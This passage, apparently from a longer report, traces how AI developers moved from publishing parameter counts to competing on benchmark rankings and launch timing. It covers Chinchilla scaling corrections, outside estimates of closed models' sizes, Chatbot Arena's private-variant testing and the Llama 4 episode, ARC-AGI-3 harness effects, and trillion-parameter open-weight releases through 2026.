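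The early stop also explained why DeepMind's estimate looked so precise. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating the best model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

The correction strengthened the main finding, because all three methods now agreed. The ratio of 20 is still only a rule of thumb, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study that found a lower ratio was best with higher-quality text. Researchers still use the formula widely, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the starting values for the fit, which others adopted from DeepMind, are "entirely heuristic".

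The corrected formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute undertraining wasted. If all the models had used DeepMind's training text, a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on 950 billion tokens would have matched Megatron-Turing NLG's loss with a third of its compute. GPT-3's loss could have been matched with about 40 percent less compute. The waste may have been greater, because in Epoch AI's reconstruction the formula underestimated the loss of the few models with the fewest tokens per parameter.

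### Smaller than compute-optimal

Chinchilla's rule minimises the cost of training. A company that offers its model as a service also pays to run it, which takes about two operations per parameter for every token. This makes it worth training a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends.

By the corrected formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30 percent more compute than training Chinchilla, but it would use 70 billion fewer operations for each token it processed for users. The saving would exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a service handling 100 billion tokens a day would reach in less than a month. The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss, however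 much text it was trained on.

According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), developers mostly tried to minimise training compute until March 2023. Demand for AI services then grew far more than they had expected, and the cost of running models became much more important. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was no larger than its predecessor but took much more compute to train. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. The smallest model on the European Commission's list, described in the first section, was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

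Erdil gives other reasons for smaller models. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, and he thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. Developers can also have a model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which is only practical if it produces tokens quickly and cheaply. They can use compute to generate better training text, which raises the total cost of training without making the model larger.

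The number of parameters a model needed to score above 60 percent on MMLU fell by a factor of 18 between 2022 and 2024. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and Scientific American reported that the smallest model to pass 60 percent in 2024 had 3.8 billion. The magazine gave the smallest size for 2022 as 540 billion, which is too high given Chinchilla's score.

### GPT-4 without a size

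When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, design and number of training tokens. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the design, including the model's size, or of the hardware, compute, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

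In 2019, OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights on safety grounds but published its size, and it did not mention competition as a reason. In 2023, it gave competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's size, which developers seldom do. It also cited safety but did not explain why. Knowing a model's size would hardly help anyone use it to write spam, though a full account of how OpenAI built GPT-4 might have helped others build similar systems sooner. OpenAI said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

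Before GPT-4's release, a rumour spread online that it would have 100 trillion parameters, 571 times as many as GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the rumour in an interview in January 2023. The number was implausible because, even at GPT-3's low ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, a dense model of that size would have needed 571 times as much text and about 330,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

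Because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, others continued to guess at it. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied Kaplan's laws to a chart in the GPT-4 report and got about 17 trillion parameters. The paper rejected this result, because such a model would have needed some 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3, and suggested that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts. Thompson's *GPT-4* (2023), a page on a private website that tracks AI models, lists 1.76 trillion parameters but also cites a figure of 1 trillion from the news site Semafor. The page describes GPT-4 as 5.7 times larger than GPT-3, which matches Semafor's figure but not the 1.76 trillion it lists. OpenAI has confirmed neither number.

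### Altman's comparison with clock speed

In April 2023, a month after the GPT-4 report, Altman said at an MIT event that the era of ever larger models was ending. Meyer (2023) reports in *Fortune* that he wanted to focus on rapidly increasing what models could do, not on their parameter count. Altman compared the competition over parameters to the one over processor speed in the 1990s and 2000s, when "everybody was trying to point to a big number" (quoted in Landymore, *Bigger, Not Always Better*).

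A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Chipmakers advertised it because it was easy for buyers to compare, but a processor that does more work in each cycle can be faster at a lower clock speed. According to The Decoder's *Large language models*, Altman gave smartphone chips as an example, since they are far more powerful than older processors and hardly anyone pays attention to their clock speed. The comparison fits Chinchilla well because it performed better per parameter than Gopher.

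Altman had an interest in playing down a number his company had just declined to publish. He also acknowledged that parameter counts might continue to rise. VentureBeat considered a GPU shortage as a possible reason for his remarks. Aidan Gomez, the head of OpenAI's competitor Cohere, thought they came from the past year's technical insight that developers might have made their models larger than necessary. Gomez's explanation for why models stopped growing agrees with DeepMind's results, but it doesn't address why OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret.

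### Estimating sizes from outside

In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. For GPT-4, he used one of the unofficial figures, 1.8 trillion. If he was right, leading models had shrunk by a factor of about 4.5 to 9 since GPT-4.

Erdil based his estimates on price and speed. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from the original GPT-4 and $10 from GPT-4o, which also produced text two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, the version in between. He calculated how quickly and cheaply a company could run models of different sizes on NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4. He had to guess OpenAI's profit margin, and wrote that the result could easily be off by a factor of two. Any error in the figure for GPT-4's size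 would also carry over to the figure for GPT-4o.

Models with open weights gave firmer evidence that developers could match GPT-4 with much smaller models. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of tests. These scores do not show that OpenAI had also matched GPT-4 with a smaller model.

Erdil did not expect the decline to last. He gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers some evidence on this by testing how many obscure facts models know. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it can't work out an obscure founding date from other knowledge, so it has to store such facts in its parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity and tested 93 open-weight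 models of known size. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, so Li could estimate a closed model's size from its score.

| Model | Li's estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

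These estimates suggest that the largest models have grown again, as Erdil predicted, but the ranges are too wide to show that GPT-5 is larger than GPT-4. Only two of the open models used to set the scale were larger than about a trillion parameters, which makes the highest estimates the least certain. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since a model that often declines to answer scores worse than one that guesses. Li, the study's only author, works for a company called Pine AI.

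Li's scores also cast some doubt on how far models shrank in 2024. GPT-4 answered 68.6 percent of the questions and GPT-4o 65.4 percent, which on Li's scale makes GPT-4o smaller by a factor of only about 1.6. Erdil estimated a factor of eight. The ranges for the individual models are wide enough to include Erdil's figures, so the two methods don't contradict each other outright, and both indicate that GPT-4o was smaller.

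The analyst firm Omdia, in an announcement carried by BizTechReports (2026), estimated that leading models had grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021. At that rate, starting from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters gives fewer than 700 billion in 2026, while starting from Wu Dao 2.0's 1.75 trillion gives about 2.2 trillion. Any such trend also relies on estimates for closed models.

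### What developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their leading model and their practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition and still the latest in October 2026, scored 13 companies. They averaged about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) urged caution about the fall because the criteria had changed. The researchers had replaced many of the questions, raised the standard for several others, and added companies that scored poorly. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, which had once claimed a size record for Jurassic-1, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

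Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, which included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3. A zero does not prove that a company kept a model's size secret, because the question about size also covers the model's components, its architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Anthropic is not among the six, but Li still had to estimate the size of its models, so a point in this category doesn't prove that a company disclosed size either.

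Wan and colleagues found that companies reveal least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models. Outsiders often have to estimate compute as well as size, although compute would be the obvious public measure to replace size. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, some developers had published too little for it to calculate compute directly, so it inferred the compute from test scores.

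Open weights reveal a model's size but not how the developer trained it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights but scored only 32 and 26 points. Training code is even scarcer. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports from another Stanford study that most notable models of 2025 were released without training code, and that models were most often released as a service.

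### Why companies stopped publishing sizes

Altman's comparison suggests one explanation, that size had become a poor guide to a model's quality. After Chinchilla, developers could not assume that a larger model would be better, and customers who chose by parameter count could easily pick the worse one. This gave companies good reason to stop boasting about size, but it does not explain why they removed the number from their technical papers. Chipmakers no longer build their advertising around clock speeds, but they still list them. The explanation also does not account for OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's training compute and data, since Chinchilla had made the amount of training data seem more important.

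The other explanation is that competitors could learn too much from a model's size, and OpenAI's own statement supports it. A competitor that knows the size can estimate how much memory the model needs and what each token costs to produce, and can then use the price to estimate the developer's profit margin. If the model is dense and was trained by Chinchilla's rule, the competitor can also calculate the training compute. With N parameters and 20N tokens, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so 280 billion parameters would imply about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Once developers began training small models for longer, size became a less reliable guide to training compute, but it was still just as useful for estimating running costs.

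Both explanations can be true, because customers and competitors use a model's size differently. Size had become a poor guide to which model was better, so a company lost little publicity by hiding it, but it was still useful to anyone trying to copy or undercut the product. Size also still indicates how many facts a model can store. Li found that factual knowledge at a given size did not improve significantly over time among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026.

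There is less evidence about why companies stopped publishing sizes than about what size reveals. In March 2023, OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding one model's size, without saying how much each mattered. It is reasonable to infer that competition also motivated other companies, and OpenAI with its later models. After years of size records, companies may also have wanted to avoid the awkwardness of announcing a flagship smaller than the last one, but no developer is known to have given this as a reason. Developers that publish their weights cannot keep the size secret, and since 2025 several of them have again announced models with more than a trillion parameters.

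## Competition over rankings and launch dates, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret in March 2023 but published its test scores, and other developers that stopped disclosing sizes have continued to publish scores. Results on standard tests, called benchmarks, replaced parameter counts in launch announcements. Independent organisations also rank models by combining results from many benchmarks or by asking users to vote. A company can use any of these rankings to compare its new model with a rival's, but a model rarely stays at the top for more than a few months.

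### How often the lead changes

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In simplified form, a model with capability C should score

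1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Because the method allows for difficulty, it can compare two models that took different benchmarks, as long as other models link the two sets. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. Some of the benchmark scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from developers, so the index is not fully independent of companies' announcements.

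Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, including Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* used these figures to report that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". That number counts changes from one model to another, and the lead moved between companies fewer times. The following sequence uses Epoch AI's scores and dates after GPT-5 and includes only the highest-scoring model for each day.

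| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.48 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.85 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.91 | 49 |
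| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.29 | Still leading in June |

Only two of these six changes passed the lead from one company to another. Google took it in November, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. In the other four, one OpenAI model replaced another in the lead.

Some changes of leader are also too small to be reliable. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.48 points, while the uncertainty range for each model is about nine points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks and models, which can reverse a close result. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the data that Epoch AI published with its analysis of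 leads, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.29 to 161.00.

Short leads can occur even if companies do not time their releases against each other. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen steadily since September 2024, at about 14 points a year. At that rate, it rises about 1.9 points in seven weeks. If several developers are improving at a similar pace and each releases a model every few months, the lead will change often.

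The choice of benchmarks can also change a ranking. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 61 on this index, level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The firm then revised the index, partly by adding harder tasks. A few days later, Astra and Fable 5.1 were tied for first place at 53 points, six points ahead of Sol. Astra apparently gained its share of the lead because the tests had changed.

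### Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 episode

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The site began in 2023 as an academic project and later became a company, first called LMArena and then Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) attributes its rise to the weakness of multiple-choice tests, which did not reflect the open-ended ways people were using chatbots.

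The site cannot simply rank models by how often they win, because some face stronger opponents than others. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, and chooses the strengths that best explain the votes if the probability that model i beats model j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

It then converts the strengths into points on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points about 51 percent.

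Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, took second place on the LMArena leaderboard. Users had voted on an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation and that differed from the one it released to the public. Meta disclosed this in small print. Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see which answers voters had preferred.

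When LMArena added the version of Maverick that Meta had actually released, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a post that ranked the released version 32nd.

Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experimented "with all types of custom variants", according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database. Meta described the experimental model as a chat-optimised version that also happened to do well on the leaderboard. But Meta chose to enter that version on the leaderboard and use its rank to publicise a release that did not include it. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged Llama 4's results, TNW reports.

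LMArena tightened its rules afterwards. Its *Leaderboard Policy*, as updated in September 2025, limits the leaderboard to models that are generally available.

### Private testing and the choice of the best variant

About three weeks after Llama 4's release, Singh and colleagues published their study of the leaderboard. Most of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it. They disclosed that they had begun to investigate after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its rivals. Their data covered about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find models that developers were testing unannounced.

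"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, identified 27 private models that Meta tested on the leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories. A developer with many private models could see how each one scored, publish the best and withdraw the rest without revealing their scores.

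Entering several variants of a model and publishing only the highest score can raise a developer's published score in two ways. First, each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so even if the variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be too high. Second, the variants may differ in quality, in which case the developer learns which one voters like best.

Singh and colleagues tried to measure both effects with Cohere's own models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

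The 17-point gap between identical copies must be due to chance, and a gap of that size is unsurprising because each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. If that range covers 95 percent of the likely error, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points above their true level on average. The 38-point gap between the different versions may be partly real, but their ranges overlap slightly.

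The study's simulation suggested much larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. The paper gives an increase of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the leaderboard's operators criticized the simulation for drawing random scores from a bell curve, which made the gain depend entirely on how wide a curve the researchers chose. Their own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests of identical models with 3,000 votes each. They add that even this gain fades as the published model collects new votes.

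The operators have the stronger argument about luck. An 11-point gain raises a model's chance of winning a contest from 50 to about 52 percent. A gain that small could still affect headlines, because the top models are often only a few points apart and journalists write about a ranking in its first days, before many new votes have come in. The operators partly accepted this in Arena's reply to the study. They promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes cast after its release.

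The two sides disagree more about choosing among variants that really differ in quality. The operators think a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that only some developers knew this help was available, so a company with weaker models could outrank a company that had stronger models but entered only once. The operators answer that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. They say they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. These figures weaken the claim of favouritism, although at least four of Cohere's nine models were part of the study. They don't explain why no academic laboratory had private models.

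The programmer Simon Willison found the operators' first reply disappointing for another reason. The operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison pointed out that this policy lets companies submit dozens of models and release whichever scores highest, and gives them an incentive to do so. The policy also hides how many attempts a high score took.

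A variant that voters prefer may not be better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of text, varying the share that came from Arena contests. They then used an AI model to judge each copy against a Meta model on 500 difficult Arena questions.

| Share of training text from the Arena | Contests won against Meta's model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
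| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30 percent | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70 percent | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the copies' success on Arena questions, while their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher, fell slightly. The operators object that these results come from a fixed set of questions and an automatic judge, so they don't show how much a model would gain with real voters. That objection to the size of the gain is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question people ask on one website without becoming more knowledgeable.

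Large companies also have more of this data to train on. The study estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4 percent of all the data from the contests and Google's received 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. The operators say they show the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that larger companies have more of these models.

### Launches on the same day

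Because leads are short, a developer that delays a release can miss the chance to rank first. Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's index for only 23 days. If Google had released the same model four weeks later, it would have ranked behind GPT-5.2 Pro. A company that wants to announce a finished model as the best available therefore has reason to release it soon, especially if it thinks a rival is about to launch. This is an inference from the scores, and there is little direct evidence that companies choose release dates this way.

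In the best-known case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. Both companies presented their models as advances in programming and in long tasks done with little supervision. Tech Newsday, in *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026), took the timing as a sign that the two companies were closely matched. Epoch AI also scored the models almost equally, at 155.55 for Opus 4.6 and 155.85 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

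A blog post by NeoAI (2026) reports that both companies had planned to announce at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier. This is weak evidence because no first-hand account is known. If it is true, Anthropic wanted to be first that morning, but this doesn't explain why both companies had already chosen the same day.

They may have picked it by chance. Suppose developers launch k models in a period of n days, and each launch is equally likely to fall on any day. The number of possible pairs of launches is k(k − 1)/2, and each pair has a probability of 1/n of falling on the same day. The expected number of same-day pairs is therefore

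k(k − 1) / 2n.

If 40 launches fell at random over 365 days, the expected number of same-day pairs would be 40 × 39 / 730, or about 2.1, and the probability of at least one such pair would be about 89 percent. If launches fell only on weekdays, there would be about 260 possible days and the expected number would rise to 3. Counting launches on neighbouring days as well would roughly triple the expected number.

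Epoch AI's data makes it possible to compare this estimate with real launches. Between 5 August 2025 and 16 June 2026, the data includes more than 50 launches, counting one per developer per day, and all of them were on weekdays. There were 226 weekdays in that period. Fifty launches spread over them at random would give 50 × 49 / 452, or about 5.4 same-day pairs. Different developers did launch on the same day on at least five dates:

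- 5 August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b
- 29 September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp
- 5 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex
- 20 April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max
- 19 May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max

Chance alone would produce about this many shared dates. One or two could still have been deliberate, since they would not stand out in a total this small. But a shared date alone is very little evidence of intent. Showing that a company timed a launch against a rival would take evidence such as a changed schedule, an internal message or a statement from someone involved.

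It is harder to tell whether larger clusters of launches are coincidences. Between 1 and 3 September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Chance may explain this, because an observer following ten developers would have found launches by any four of them just as striking. If each of the ten launched five models a year on random working days, four or more would launch within three days about once every two years. Chance would seem a much less likely explanation if someone had singled out these four companies beforehand. Even if each launched ten models a year on random working days, all four would launch within some three-day period less than once in 20 years.

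Launch dates can also cluster because of the calendar, since companies tend to avoid the same holidays and early September follows the summer break. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary, describes Astra as launching into competition with Anthropic's and Google's latest models. That describes the market Astra entered, but it does not show that OpenAI chose the date because of those models.

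Changes in the Chatbot Arena rankings offer some evidence that companies keep models ready to release in response to a rival. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's updated GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues argue that Google could hardly have topped the list twice in a week without testing several variants at once, because developing a model takes much longer. Their argument about testing is convincing, but it is weaker evidence that Google was responding to OpenAI, since Google might have planned to release the second model that week anyway.

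### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple video games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game.

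To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each frame, passes its chosen action back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play it can see. ARC Prize deliberately keeps its standard harness simple and the same for every company's models, so that differences in score reflect the models.

Five weeks before it launched Astra, OpenAI objected to the standard harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the official test, which uses games that developers can't see beforehand. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest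 messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings to keep the reasoning and summarise the record when it grew too long, as its own products do. On a public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

When Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses and published all the results. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning and summarising. The "effort" setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts.

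| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. With OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run.

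The two scores are useful for different purposes. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. A customer who uses those tools will get results closer to the second score. Comparing Astra with a rival's model requires either the first score or a test of the rival's model with its own best tools.

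News reports often did neither. TNW writes that the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, and that TNW had printed it too. Astra, the newer model, got its score on the favourable harness, while Sol's came from the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement over Sol. The nearest figure for Sol with retained reasoning and summaries is the 38.3 percent it scored on the public games.

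Astra's lead over its rivals also depends on the harness. On the standard harness, it scored about twice as high as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent. But the team behind Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 reached 99.95 percent with the team's own harness. This is the vendor's claim, and other harnesses may give a model more help than OpenAI's features gave Astra. If the claim is correct, Astra's large lead disappears when each model uses its most favourable harness.

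OpenAI cited the result to support its claim that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the benchmark's games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

OpenAI also changed some of the other scores in its launch post after publishing it. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that five measures had changed within hours. Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2 to 2 percent, and Sol's from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. TNW reports that Astra's figure later returned to 4.2 percent, and that Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8 to 78 percent before ending at 83 percent.

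OpenAI told Fortune that it made the fixes so the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while developers settle the model version and test settings. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical and used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Most of the changes favoured OpenAI, but some raised the scores of Anthropic's models. The changes alone don't show whether OpenAI was correcting mistakes or looking for better numbers.

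### How rankings differ from size records

OpenAI's launch post compared Astra's scores with those of Fable 5.1, much as NVIDIA had described Megatron-LM in 2019 as a multiple of GPT-2's size. Developers had some freedom to choose the terms of such comparisons. Salesforce had to add "publicly released" to call CTRL the largest language model, and OpenAI's claim of 99.9 percent depended on the harness that used OpenAI's own features.

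Benchmark scores are arguably more meaningful than parameter counts because they measure something a model has done. Google's comparison of its Switch models showed that a developer can add a trillion parameters as extra experts and get a model that is little better. Solving nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3 requires a system that can play them, although the software around the model may deserve part of the credit. But scores are harder to check and easier to influence. Anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters and get the same answer, while Astra's score on one benchmark ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 percent depending on the settings.

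Competition over rankings also puts different pressure on release dates than competition over size. A company chooses a model's size before training, but it learns the model's scores only near the end of development, when it may be only a few weeks ahead of the next competitor. If it then delays the release for any reason, including further testing, it can lose that lead.

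## Trillion-parameter announcements since 2025

In mid-2025 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. By December 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon had also published the weights of models with more than a trillion parameters, and Moonshot had published those of a model with 2.8 trillion. All of these models are mixtures of experts, so each uses only a few percent of its parameters to process a token.

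| Model and developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | Mid-2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | Weights |
| Qwen3-Max, Alibaba | September 2025 | About 1 trillion | | | Service |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Weights |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Service, then weights |
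| Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Service, then weights of a text-only version |
| Large 4, Mistral | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 to 52 billion | 5% | Service, then weights |
| Ergo, Amazon | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 5% | Weights and service |

### Records and mistaken figures

In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro became the largest open-weights model, with 1.6 trillion parameters according to DeepSeek's model card. *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture*, a summary of the launch, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the next largest, with 1.1 trillion. Another leading Chinese model, GLM-5.1 from the Beijing company Zhipu, had 754 billion, according to the same summary.

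Moonshot retook the record in July. It first offered K3 as a service and promised the weights by 27 July, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it published them that day. In its model card, quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot calls K3 "the world's first open 3T-class model". The word "open" excludes closed models, most of which have no published size, and "3T-class" rounds 2.8 trillion parameters up to 3 trillion. K3 was 75 percent larger than V4-Pro and would have held a record without the rounding, but the rounding let Moonshot claim 3 trillion before anyone had reached it.

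A week later Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) stated that the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and used 95 billion of them at a time, and claimed only that it was the company's own largest model. Some reports, however, described it as larger than K3. Eight days after Alibaba's statement, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article about the prospect of ten-trillion-parameter models, gave the size of Qwen 3.8 as 3.5 trillion.

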